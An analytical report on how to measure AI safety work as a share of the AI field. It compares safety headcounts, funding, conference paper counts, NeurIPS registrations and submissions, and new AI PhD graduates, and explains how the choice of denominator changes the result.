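# Choosing a Denominator for the Size of the AI Field

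## How the safety share is calculated and what is counted as safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Technical safety researchers look for ways to make a model follow its developers' intentions, study what goes on inside it, and test it for dangerous abilities. Others work on laws, standards, company policy and public advocacy, usually called governance or non-technical safety. About three quarters of the field's technical organisations date from 2021 or later.

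AI is a far larger field than AI safety and has grown very quickly, so people who follow safety work often ask what share of the field it makes up. Some are choosing a career or a charity, and reason that an extra person or dollar does more good where fewer people and dollars have already gone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a much-read 2023 essay, used this reasoning and argued that far fewer people worked on the problem than an outsider would guess. Others want to hold companies to a target. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power, cites two such targets. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development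 budgets go to safety and ethical use. Gan's own baseline scenario allocates 5 percent of compute to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers.

Each of these figures is a safety share, which is a count of safety effort divided by a measure of the whole AI field. Calculating it involves choices about both the numerator and the denominator.

### The arithmetic

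Let S stand for the safety count and F for the measure of the field.

safety share = S / F

Over any period S and F each have a growth multiple, which is the value at the end divided by the value at the start. The share changes by the ratio of the two multiples:

change in the share = (growth multiple of S) / (growth multiple of F)

The share therefore rises only when S grows faster than F. If safety effort doubles while the field triples, the share falls.

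An invented country has 10 safety researchers in 2022 and 20 in 2025. Over the same period, its AI companies grow from 1,000 to 1,500 staff, and annual investment in them rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. Relative to company staff, the number of safety researchers rises from 1 percent to 1.33 percent, an increase of a third. Relative to investment, it falls from 10 researchers per billion dollars to 4, a drop of 60 percent. Both calculations are correct, so someone who wanted good or bad news could choose the measure that gave it. In the real figures for 2022 to 2025, the safety share also rises on some measures and falls steeply on others.

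Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted the papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 by topic. They found 160 safety papers among 10,736 in 2023 and 1,282 among 20,160 in 2025. Safety papers grew by a factor of 8.0 and all papers by a factor of 1.88, so by the formula the safety share grew by a factor of 4.3, from 1.5 percent to 6.4 percent.

A safety count that doubles in three years grows by 26 percent a year, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. Its share of the field falls if the chosen measure of the field grew faster than that over the same three years, and rises if the measure grew more slowly.

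Safety work can grow even while its share falls. In Gan's scenario, the company's computing power doubles every six months, so a safety team with a fixed 5 percent of it has twice as much after half a year. The team's share would have to halve in that time for its computing power to stay the same.

### Matched units, mixed ratios, stocks and flows

Silva and Oduro divide the number of safety papers by the number of AI papers. Both counts use the same unit, so the result is a true proportion, and 6.4 percent means about one paper in sixteen. The same is true when dividing people by people or dollars by dollars.

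Many safety shares mix units, such as safety researchers per billion dollars of investment. The level of such a ratio means little, because four researchers per billion dollars is neither high nor low in itself, and the number changes if you count in euros. Its growth multiple is more useful, because dividing the final value by the starting value cancels the units. Growth multiples are therefore the only fair way to compare people, dollars and chips. But a mixed ratio's growth also reflects changes in price. If AI engineers become twice as expensive, a company can double its spending without adding an engineer, and the number of safety researchers per billion dollars will halve even though the ratio of safety researchers to engineers has not changed.

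The numerator should also be a subset of the denominator, so matching units is not quite enough. Every safety paper that Silva and Oduro counted is also one of the accepted papers they divided by. But a count of everyone who works on AI safety includes policy analysts at think tanks, who are not on the payroll of any AI company. Dividing that count by the number of AI company employees therefore does not give a share of those employees.

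Mixing stocks and flows causes a subtler problem. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the number of people who work in the field today. A flow is an amount per year, such as new graduates or money invested. Flows can grow much faster than stocks. Suppose a field employs 1,000 people, nobody leaves, and yearly hiring doubles from 100 to 200. The flow has grown by a multiple of 2.0, but after a year at the new rate the stock is 1,200, a multiple of only 1.2. Dividing a safety headcount (a stock) by yearly investment (a flow) during a boom will give a falling share partly for this reason, whatever companies think about safety.

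### What belongs on top of the fraction

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, defines AI safety broadly, as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition. According to the paper, however, researchers and governing bodies use a narrower idea of safety in practice, and often treat research that fits the broad definition as outside the field or at its edge.

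Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition of safety, although they criticize it for leaving out harm to Black communities. They adopted it because it determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' own safety rules. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put work on bias and privacy in a separate class called ethics, and general work on reliability in another.

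Their results show how much the safety share depends on what is counted as safety. Over the six years they counted 2,182 safety papers out of 69,290, or 3.1 percent. Adding the 4,226 ethics papers, as the broad definition would probably require, raises the share to 9.2 percent. Counting only the papers on the topics closest to catastrophe (scheming and deception by AI systems, methods for controlling untrustworthy ones, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk) leaves 28 papers, or 0.04 percent. With the same denominator, the highest share is more than two hundred times the lowest.

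Language models sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the sorting is also somewhat noisy. When Silva and Oduro ran a second model over a sample, it agreed with the first 85 percent of the time on whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was central enough to count. Two models that pass most papers will often agree by chance, so this figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Where the two models disagreed, a human reader agreed with the first in 29 of 34 cases.

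Counts of people are disputed in the same way. In June 2026 *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. One commenter objected that a few hundred people were doing what he would call direct alignment work, including research on how to supervise AI systems at scale, how their behaviour generalises, and what happens inside them. The disagreement was mostly about whether work on today's models counts if it might not carry over to superhuman ones, which better data would not settle.

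### McAleese's headcounts for 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese has produced the most detailed public headcounts of the field, and this report uses them as its safety counts throughout. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. For 2022, he estimated about 300 FTEs in technical safety and 100 in non-technical safety, or 400 in all. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for September 2025, or 1,100 in all.

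Both counts start from a list of organisations. In 2022 he estimated a headcount for each one from its staff pages, conversations with employees, publications and LinkedIn. He then added about 80 people outside these organisations, such as independent researchers and academics. In 2025 he found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and visited their websites himself. He used each group's team page, LinkedIn and recent output to judge how many people worked on safety full time.

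The technical list for 2025 has 70 entries with 629 FTEs, of which 67 organisations with 604 FTEs were still active. The largest entries are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, the AI company Anthropic with 40, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI models can do) with 31, and Google DeepMind with 30. Smaller ones include individual professors' research groups and a few one-person entries. The non-technical list covers 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. These organisations include the European AI Office, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the campaign group Pause AI.

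Ranges for such counts are wide. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also put the 2022 total at about 300, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,500.

### Objections to the counts

Readers most often complained that McAleese had counted too few people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said the list gave the centre 10 technical FTEs when he would have put 18. He thought the list also missed many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves safety institutes, and academics who spend most of their time on safety but never use the label. In his view, McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and should say so. McAleese agreed that he was using that number as a stand-in for the size of the field. He said he might add an "other" category, which the 2022 count had but the 2025 count did not.

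Readers also questioned the counts for company teams. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 on the list, and another found the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic surprisingly small. McAleese replied that he had looked at the companies' research agendas and counted teams that work on safety full time. He conceded that many other employees might do safety work some of the time and could together add a good deal.

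An outside estimate suggests how large that addition might be. In March, Olson (2026) published a rough count of safety staff at the leading AI companies in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she arrived at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI. Six months earlier, McAleese put OpenAI's total at 15 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs. Hiring does not explain a gap that large, so Olson's count must include people whom McAleese would have left out, perhaps staff who filter harmful content or handle misuse. Mentat notes, however, that the column gives no definition of safety for its figure.

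On the non-technical side, the objection was instead that the estimates were too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese credited with 25 FTEs, said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes. McAleese said he had guessed a fraction for each organisation and offered to lower this one. After a similar exchange over the 2022 list, he had settled on 4 for the same centre. The two figures suggest sixfold growth, but by the member's estimate the increase was only from 4 to about 6.

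These errors distort a growth multiple only if the part of the field McAleese missed grew at a different rate from the part he found. If he found only half of the field in both 2022 and 2025, both counts are too low, but the multiple between them is exactly right. The rates probably did differ in universities. In a reply to a forum question, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety work in academia had grown faster than the organisations he tracked. The conference data also suggest faster growth, since safety papers multiplied by eight in two years while his technical headcount doubled in three. Papers are a looser measure, because a researcher can change topic in a month and abstracts may include a word because it is fashionable. But the gap is wide enough that the headcount more likely understates growth than overstates it.

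### Three growth multiples

McAleese also fitted a curve to his technical data for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21 percent a year, or a factor of 1.77 over three years. This estimate is flawed because he assigned each organisation's 2025 size to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs on the list, so the dataset includes 30 safety researchers there in 2010, several years before such a team existed.

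This overstates the size of the field in its early years and makes its growth look slower. A reader who was in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then. The dataset had about 50, and McAleese accepted that this was too high. Another reader noticed that the new data showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version had shown fewer than 50. He wondered whether McAleese was still finding people who had been in the field for years, in which case the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. McAleese attributed the change partly to a longer list and partly to the method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation began with about one person and grew linearly to its current size, and he dropped that assumption in 2025.

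Adding up the published rows shows the effect on the last three years. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 386 FTEs, compared with the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time. Growth from 386 to 604 is a factor of 1.56, even lower than the fitted curve gives.

Comparing his two separate estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, avoids the problem and gives the reference multiple of 2.0. However, the 300 included the 80 or so unaffiliated people, most of whom have no counterpart in the 2025 list. Without them, the count for organisations alone rose from roughly 220 to 600, a multiple of about 2.7. The reference multiple lies between this figure, which may be closer to the truth for organisations but leaves out everybody else, and one that is too low for a known reason. It is a reasonable middle value, but not a precise one.

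Adding non-technical staff gives totals of 400 and 1,100, a ratio of 2.75. The non-technical count alone rose from 100 to 500. Some of that growth is real, since the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes all opened after 2022, but some comes from a broader definition, as with the Leverhulme Centre. Of the 489 FTEs in the published non-technical table, 294 belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese estimated the whole non-technical field at 100. Either those organisations nearly tripled in size or he had broadened what he counted.

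| Safety count | 2022 | 2025 | Growth multiple | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, fitted curve | n/a | n/a | 1.77 | 21% |
| Technical, two separate estimates (reference) | 300 | 600 | 2.0 | 26% |
| All safety | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 | 40% |

The last column can also be used to test any denominator. For example, if a measure of the AI field grew by 30 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, the safety share fell using the reference count and rose using the count of all safety work.

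Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for 2026 by the same method. Olson's column is the nearest thing to an update, but it covers only four companies, and its definition of a safety job is unknown. Comparing her 373 with McAleese's 1,100 would mix two different definitions, so the window has to end in 2025.

### Money spent on safety

Investment and spending figures are in dollars, so they don't pair naturally with headcounts. Comparing safety with them requires a yearly series of safety funding, and the available one is poor. Most of the traceable safety funding comes from philanthropists, many of them connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good.

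For 2025 the best source is *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers whose rows add up to about $554 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied $400 million of that, followed by Longview Philanthropy with $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with $35 million. The SFF figure seems sound, since a separate breakdown, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, gives $34 million for AI. The Coefficient Giving figure is less certain because it is based on public grants from two of the foundation's funds, and the compiler did not know how much it gave without publishing it. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives through another.

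Less information is available for 2022. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, before its parent company went bankrupt. Some of those grants may never have been paid out. For 2023, it lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, for a total of $80 million. If these three gave about as much in 2022 as in 2023, the 2022 total including the FTX Future Fund was around $110 million. That assumption is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's grants vary from year to year when it pays for several years at once.

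The increase from $110 million to $554 million is about fivefold, far above any of the headcount multiples. It probably overstates the growth, because the 2025 list includes funders that the earlier figures leave out. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) has the same problem. A search of Open Philanthropy's public database suggested that as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks was missing, and the corrected totals for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable with those for earlier years. Funding has almost certainly grown, though. Longview alone directed more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and the funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.8 billion in total in 2026.

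The philanthropic series leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese's overview estimated this at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up. He multiplied a guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. He called the estimate conservative because he based the doubling on the accounts of non-profits, which use much less compute than companies. At his upper figure of $600,000 per person, Olson's 373 people would cost over $220 million a year, still without most of the compute. The philanthropic series is therefore a lower bound on safety spending, and its multiple of 5 is too rough to be more than a cross-check on the headcounts.

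## NeurIPS attendance and submissions

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly meeting for researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. It began in 1987 and now fills a large convention centre for about a week each December. Researchers present papers that referees have approved, mostly by standing next to a poster and answering questions. They can also attend lectures, tutorials and smaller, specialised workshops, and companies run a trade show.

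People often measure the size of the AI field by the number of NeurIPS registrations or paper submissions. Both are convenient because NeurIPS (2025) gives a registration total for every year since 2010, and the website Paper Copilot lists submissions for most years since 2001. The conference covers most of machine learning, so a boom in almost any topic raises its totals. Registrations count people, so they are easier to compare with a safety headcount than dollars or chips are.

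### Registrations from 2015 to 2025

| Year | Place | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Montreal | 3,852 |
| 2018 | Montreal | 8,648 |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 |
| 2020 | Online only | 22,823 |
| 2021 | Online only | 17,091 |
| 2022 | New Orleans and online | 15,390 |
| 2023 | New Orleans and online | 16,382 |
| 2024 | Vancouver and online | 19,756 |
| 2025 | San Diego, Mexico City and online | 26,382 |

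Between 2022 and 2025 the total grew by a factor of 1.71, or about 20 percent a year. The reference count of technical safety researchers doubled over the same period, so safety grew faster than the field as measured by the official totals.

Attendance totals do not measure the same thing every year. In 2020 and 2021 the conference took place only online, so people could attend without travelling. Registrations rose 76 percent from 2019 to 2020, then fell in each of the next two years, although AI research did not shrink between 2020 and 2022.

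Online registrations still made up a large part of the total in 2022, the first year of the reference window. NeurIPS (2023) reports 15,390 registrations that year, with 9,835 in person in New Orleans and 5,555 online. In 2023 there were 13,307 in person and 3,075 online, so in-person registrations rose by 35 percent while the total rose by only 6.4 percent. By 2025 online registrations had fallen to 2,366, and about 24,000 people registered to attend in person.

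Counting only in-person registrations gives a growth multiple of about 2.4, well above the 2.0 for technical safety researchers. By this measure, safety shrinks relative to the field, even though the conference, years and safety count are the same.

Neither figure is clearly right. The total correctly counts someone who watched from home in 2022 and travelled in 2025 once in each year, while the in-person figure treats that person as new. The in-person figure also starts from a low point, since fewer people travelled to New Orleans in 2022 than had registered for Vancouver in 2019. But some of the 5,555 online registrants in 2022 were probably casual viewers with little reason to register again, and as they dropped out, the total understated growth among committed researchers. That group probably grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.4. The safety multiple of 2.0 falls inside this range,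 so we can't tell from NeurIPS registrations whether technical safety grew faster or slower than the field.

The 2025 figures also do not add up. NeurIPS reports about 24,500 registrants in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online. These sum to 27,329, which is 947 more than the published total of 26,382. For the total to be right, San Diego would need to have had 23,553 registrants, which is too far from 24,500 to be explained by rounding to the nearest hundred. Perhaps the organisers took the San Diego figure and the total on different days, or removed cancellations from only one of them.

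The discrepancy is less than 4 percent and matters little here. With the larger total, registrations grew by a factor of 1.78 instead of 1.71, which is still below the safety multiple. The in-person multiple is 2.44 if one subtracts online registrations from the published total and 2.54 if one adds the two cities together. Both are above the safety multiple. The official total is not exact, although it is given to the last digit.

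### Seats, cities and recruiters

Registrations also depend on how many seats the organisers can offer. In 2018 researchers submitted 50 percent more papers than in 2017, but registrations rose by only 8 percent. The next year the conference moved from Montreal to Vancouver, and registrations rose by 50 percent. Limited capacity in 2018 probably explains both changes, since tickets that year sold out within minutes. A growth rate that starts or ends in such a year reflects venue capacity as much as the size of the field.

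NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one registration for each accepted paper in its core tracks, for a named author who must present it. The paper's other authors compete with the general public for the remaining places, which are first come, first served, followed by a waiting list. A paper with eight authors may therefore add just one person to attendance. When the venue is full, attendance is roughly the number of presenters and organisers plus the remaining seats, so it is a poor measure of how many people wanted to come.

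The effect of location is harder to isolate. San Diego is much closer than Vancouver to the Californian AI companies, and registrations rose by 34 percent when the conference moved there in 2025. But submissions, which researchers can make from anywhere, rose by 38 percent that year, so most of the increase in registrations would probably have happened in another large city too.

Companies come to NeurIPS to hire as well as to present research. The 2025 trade show had 50 demonstrations, talks and workshops. The 2026 registration form lets attendees tell sponsors they are looking for a job, and NeurIPS then shares their profiles (NeurIPS, 2026). The published totals do not separate researchers from recruiters, investors or job hunters, so the number of people in these other groups is unknown. It probably grows when companies are hiring heavily. Registrations would then partly follow the amount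 of money in AI, one of the influences that a count of people is supposed to avoid.

The range of research at the conference has widened too. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes newcomers with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology. A psychologist who starts using language models and registers for NeurIPS adds one to the registration total but not to the number of researchers in the world. Whether the AI field has grown by one depends on what the measure is for. The psychologist should probably be counted in an estimate of how many people could in principle work on safety, but probably not in an estimate of how many are making AI systems more capable.

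### Other conferences

Adding several conferences together can reduce the effect of a single venue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics, puts total attendance at major AI conferences at about 101,120 in 2025. NeurIPS accounts for 26 percent of this. The next largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with about 11,040, and the computer vision conference CVPR, with 9,380.

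Stanford HAI lists 16 conferences in the text, but its charts include a 17th, the language processing conference ACL, which had 6,330 attendees. The individual figures add up to the published total only if ACL is included. The 16 conferences named in the text had just under 95,000 attendees.

The combined figure counts visits, so a researcher who goes to NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR in one year appears three times. Two of the conferences are listed with exactly 8,000 attendees each, and these numbers appear to be organisers' estimates. Stanford HAI warns that its totals mix online and in-person attendance and that organisers find online attendance hard to measure. The total also includes ICCV, a computer vision conference that had 7,730 attendees in 2025 and takes place only in odd-numbered years. Comparing 2022 with 2025 would count ICCV only in the later year and so overstate the field's growth.

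The safety share also depends on whether the denominator is one conference or many. The 600 technical safety researchers of 2025 equal 2.27 percent of NeurIPS registrations but 0.59 percent of attendance at all the conferences combined. Neither figure is the proportion of AI researchers who work on safety, because nobody knows how many AI researchers attend no conference. The combined total is useful mainly as a check on NeurIPS, and for that purpose its growth matters more than its level.

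### Submissions and the tracks they include

Submission counts avoid several of these problems. Venue capacity doesn't limit them, and authors who cannot get a visa or pay for a flight can still submit. But NeurIPS has several tracks, each with its own call for papers, and published figures differ in which tracks they cover. The main track takes ordinary research papers. A separate track takes papers on datasets and on benchmarks, which are tests for AI systems. In 2025 NeurIPS added a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view.

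| Year | Main track | Datasets and benchmarks | Position papers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,411 | n/a | none | n/a |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 987 | none | 13,330 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 1,820 | none | 17,491 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 1,995 | about 700 | about 24,300 |

The figures for 2024, and the figure of 987 for 2023, come from NeurIPS (2024). In its September 2023 newsletter, NeurIPS (2023) reported 13,330 submissions without naming the tracks. The main and datasets tracks together received 13,332, so the newsletter's total must include both. For 2025, the chairs reported 21,575 valid submissions to the main track alone. The other two figures for 2025 come from root, a user of the CSPaper forum for researchers, who summarized the chairs' posts and noted that only 496 of the position papers were viable.

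Submissions to the NeurIPS main track grew 38 percent from 2024 to 2025. The NeurIPS fact sheets give 17,491 total submissions for 2024 and 21,575 submissions for 2025, but the 2024 figure covers two tracks and the 2025 figure covers only the main track. Comparing them directly gives growth of 23 percent.

The main-track figure for 2022 is from Paper Copilot, an unofficial source. There is good reason to trust it, because Paper Copilot's totals for 2020 and 2024 match the organisers' and its 2023 total is consistent with the newsletter. Its 2025 row, however, shows only 5,526 submissions, 95 percent of them accepted, because it leaves out most of the rejected papers. Paper Copilot also includes withdrawn papers and those rejected without review, while the chairs' 2025 figure counts only valid submissions, so comparing the two figures may slightly understate growth between 2022 and 2025.

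NeurIPS submissions grew from 10,411 in 2022 to 21,575 in 2025, a factor of 2.07, or 27 percent a year. Annual growth rose from 19 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2025.

Growth seems to have sped up again in 2026. NeurIPS does not appear to have published its total submissions, but according to *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), by the European AI research network ELLIS, accepted items rose 46 percent, from 6,233 in 2025 to 9,112 in 2026. The conference's programme list, *Downloads 2026* (2026), has 9,278 entries including workshops, which is consistent with that count. The main track has accepted between 24 and 27 percent of submissions every year since 2021. If that held in 2026 and all the tracks grew at about the same pace, the main track received somewhat over 30,000 papers. This is a rough guess, since the 9,112 also includes journal papers that authors can present at the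 conference.

Total AI research output has grown much more slowly. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, 6.3 percent more than in 2023, while main-track submissions to NeurIPS rose by 27 percent. Some of the gap may arise because databases take time to list recent work, and Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications. But the gap is large enough that NeurIPS has almost certainly been receiving a growing share of what AI researchers write, so its submissions are a poor guide to the growth of AI research.

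### Why papers can grow faster than people

For every 100 people who registered, researchers submitted 52 main-track papers in 2019, 68 in 2022 and 82 in 2025. Part of the rise after 2022 comes from the fall in online tickets, since submissions grew more slowly than in-person registrations from 2022 to 2025. But between 2019 and 2025, submissions grew by a factor of 3.2 and total registrations by a factor of 2.0.

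Each author may simply be writing more papers. The evidence is thin, and the little from NeurIPS itself suggests the opposite. ELLIS found that its researchers contributed to 804 accepted items in 2025 and 1,187 in 2026, while the number of different ELLIS authors rose from 576 to 940. Items per author therefore fell 10 percent, from 1.40 to 1.26. But these researchers are a select group, and admitting many new members tends to lower a network's average. The figures also cover only accepted work, so an author who submits six papers and has none accepted adds six to the submission count but does not appear in the ELLIS data.

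Resubmission is another candidate. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of main-track papers, and many authors revise their rejected papers and submit them again, at NeurIPS or elsewhere, so the same research can be counted in two or three years. This certainly inflates each year's count, but it raises the growth multiple only if authors have become more likely to resubmit, as a simple calculation can show. Let r be the fraction of one year's unsuccessful papers that are resubmitted to NeurIPS the next year.

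new papers = submissions − r × (unsuccessful papers from the year before)

Suppose that r, the fraction of unsuccessful papers resubmitted the next year, is one half. In 2021, 6,788 papers were unsuccessful, so 3,394 of the 10,411 submissions in 2022 were resubmissions and 7,017 were new. In 2024, 11,634 were unsuccessful, so 5,817 of the submissions in 2025 were resubmissions and 15,758 were new. New papers therefore grew by a factor of 2.25 from 2022 to 2025, even more than total submissions did. If new papers had grown only as fast as registrations, by a factor of 1.71, r would have had to rise from 50 percent to 82 percent in three years. This suggests that resubmission explains little of the growth, though the calculation ignores papers that come to NeurIPS after a rejection elsewhere, and nobody has measured r.

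AI-assisted writing is the only explanation that NeurIPS has measured. The 2026 position paper track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. In a post from NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs describe checking this with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram divides a paper into passages of around 250 to 350 words and flags any it rates more than 75 percent likely to contain AI-generated text.

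| Papers checked | Number | At least half of passages flagged | At least 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |

As a control, the chairs also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on the fairness and transparency of AI, all written before ChatGPT came out. None scored 50 percent or more. The highest scores in the table are less reliable, because Pangram can flag a long passage when only a small part of it comes from an AI system. When the chairs cut the passages to about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90 percent flagged dropped from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. They rejected 178 papers outright and asked the researchers behind another 123 for proof that they had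 done the writing.

The chairs show that AI-written text has become common, but not that it caused the increase in papers. Position papers written mostly by people, meaning those with fewer than half of their passages flagged, fell from about 383 in 2025 to about 286 in 2026, while the total nearly doubled. Some authors must have switched to AI for a paper they would have submitted anyway, and Pangram's results do not distinguish them from authors who would not otherwise have submitted. The track's growth is also uncertain. The chairs checked 536 papers for 2025, but root reported about 700. Measured from 700, the track grew by 39 percent, not 81 percent.

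For the reference window, the datasets track is more informative than the position papers. Its papers usually involve collecting data or running experiments, as most main-track papers do, and in early 2025 a language model could not easily produce one from a single prompt. Pangram flagged at least half of the passages in only 5.6 percent of the 2025 sample. If the main track was similar, AI-written papers can account for only a small part of the doubling between 2022 and 2025, though authors may have used AI in ways that Pangram does not detect, such as writing code for experiments. By 2026 the share in the datasets track had risen to 43.7 percent, which makes AI-written papers a much larger problem for any comparison that extends beyond 2025. Submission counts may soon depend more on how easy papers are to produce than on how many people do research.

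Larger student cohorts probably matter too, since many students need published papers to graduate or get a job. Unlike the other explanations, this one means more people are working in the field. Students enter the submission count when they submit a paper, but they enter the registration count only if they get a ticket and can afford to travel. To the extent that students explain the rise in submissions, the registration count understates the field's growth.

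### Three cities in 2026

The 2026 conference is the first that NeurIPS (2026) has held at three sites. The main meeting is in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. This makes the next registration total hard to compare with earlier ones. Researchers and students in Paris who would not have flown to Australia can now attend locally, so attendance may rise even if the field has not grown. But some people who would have gone to a single large meeting may stay at home because many of the people they hoped to see will be at another site.

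The number of seats has also changed. In 2025 the conference had 63 workshops across its two cities. For 2026 it accepted 102, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, and explained that acceptance rates differed partly because the venues had different numbers of rooms (NeurIPS, 2026). Each accepted workshop paper comes with a reserved registration for one of its authors, so more rooms lead directly to more registrations. But seats do not seem to have been scarce everywhere. After dealing with authors and waiting lists, the organisers reopened registration to the public for the remaining places in Sydney and Atlanta, according to the meeting's home page, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026).

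The three totals may also be hard to add up. Paris tested its registration system separately from the other two cities, and the 2025 figures did not add up even though there was only one small second site. Anyone who extends the series to 2026 should at least look for separate figures for each city and for online registrations. Submissions are less affected because authors' stated city preferences did not influence whether NeurIPS accepted their papers, though a closer venue may still have persuaded some people to submit.

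### Technical safety researchers per registrant and per paper

The table below divides the reference count of technical safety researchers (300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025) by each NeurIPS series. The in-person figure for 2025 is the published total minus online registrations.

| Denominator | 2022 | 2025 | Growth multiple | Safety researchers per 100, 2022 | Safety researchers per 100, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
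| All registrations | 15,390 | 26,382 | 1.71 | 1.95 | 2.27 |
| In-person registrations | 9,835 | 24,016 | 2.44 | 3.05 | 2.50 |
| Main-track submissions | 10,411 | 21,575 | 2.07 | 2.88 | 2.78 |

Technical safety grew about 17 percent relative to all registrations, but shrank 18 percent relative to in-person registrations and 3 percent relative to submissions. The 3 percent drop is far too small to mean anything given how uncertain the headcounts are.

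The first two rows are ratios to attendance, not percentages of attendees, because safety researchers do not have to go to NeurIPS. Some prefer other conferences, some publish mainly on forums or company websites, and some do unpublished work. The 2.27 therefore does not mean that one in 44 people in the San Diego convention centre worked on safety. The true share could be lower if most safety researchers stayed away, or higher because many attendees work on safety occasionally without belonging to any of the organisations in the headcount.

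The ratio of safety researchers to NeurIPS submissions barely changed between 2022 and 2025, but the share of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count more than quadrupled in two years. Both can be true if people outside the headcount wrote many of the new safety papers.

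## New AI PhD graduates

A count of new AI doctorates includes nearly everyone only once, because few people earn more than one PhD, whereas NeurIPS attendance figures count a regular attendee every year. It also leaves out the recruiters and curious visitors who attend the conference. The best-known figures cover the United States and Canada and come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association has run every year since 1974.

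### How the Taulbee Survey counts AI PhDs

Each autumn the association surveys departments that award PhDs in computer science, computer engineering or information. The departments report how many doctorates they awarded in the previous academic year, along with each graduate's specialty and first job if known. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) covers doctorates awarded from July 2023 to June 2024, so "2024 graduates" here means people who finished in that period.

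Every graduate goes under one of 19 specialties, or under "other" or "unknown". AI and machine learning are one specialty. Robotics and computer vision are another, with 107 graduates in 2024, although most people would call much of that work AI. A student who trained a model to find tumours in scans could reasonably go under AI, vision or biomedical informatics.

Departments listed 545 graduates under AI and machine learning in 2024 and gave no specialty for another 545. AI accounted for 30 percent of the graduates with a listed specialty. If it was equally common among the rest, the AI count omits about 164 PhDs because of missing specialties alone.

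The association also heard from only 157 of 314 departments in 2024, down from 182 of 297 in 2022. Its count excludes doctorates from departments of statistics, mathematics or linguistics, even if the thesis is about language models.

### Growth from 2022 to 2024

Stanford HAI uses the Taulbee data to count new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, academia or government in the two countries.

| First job | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
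|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 362 | 388 | 442 |

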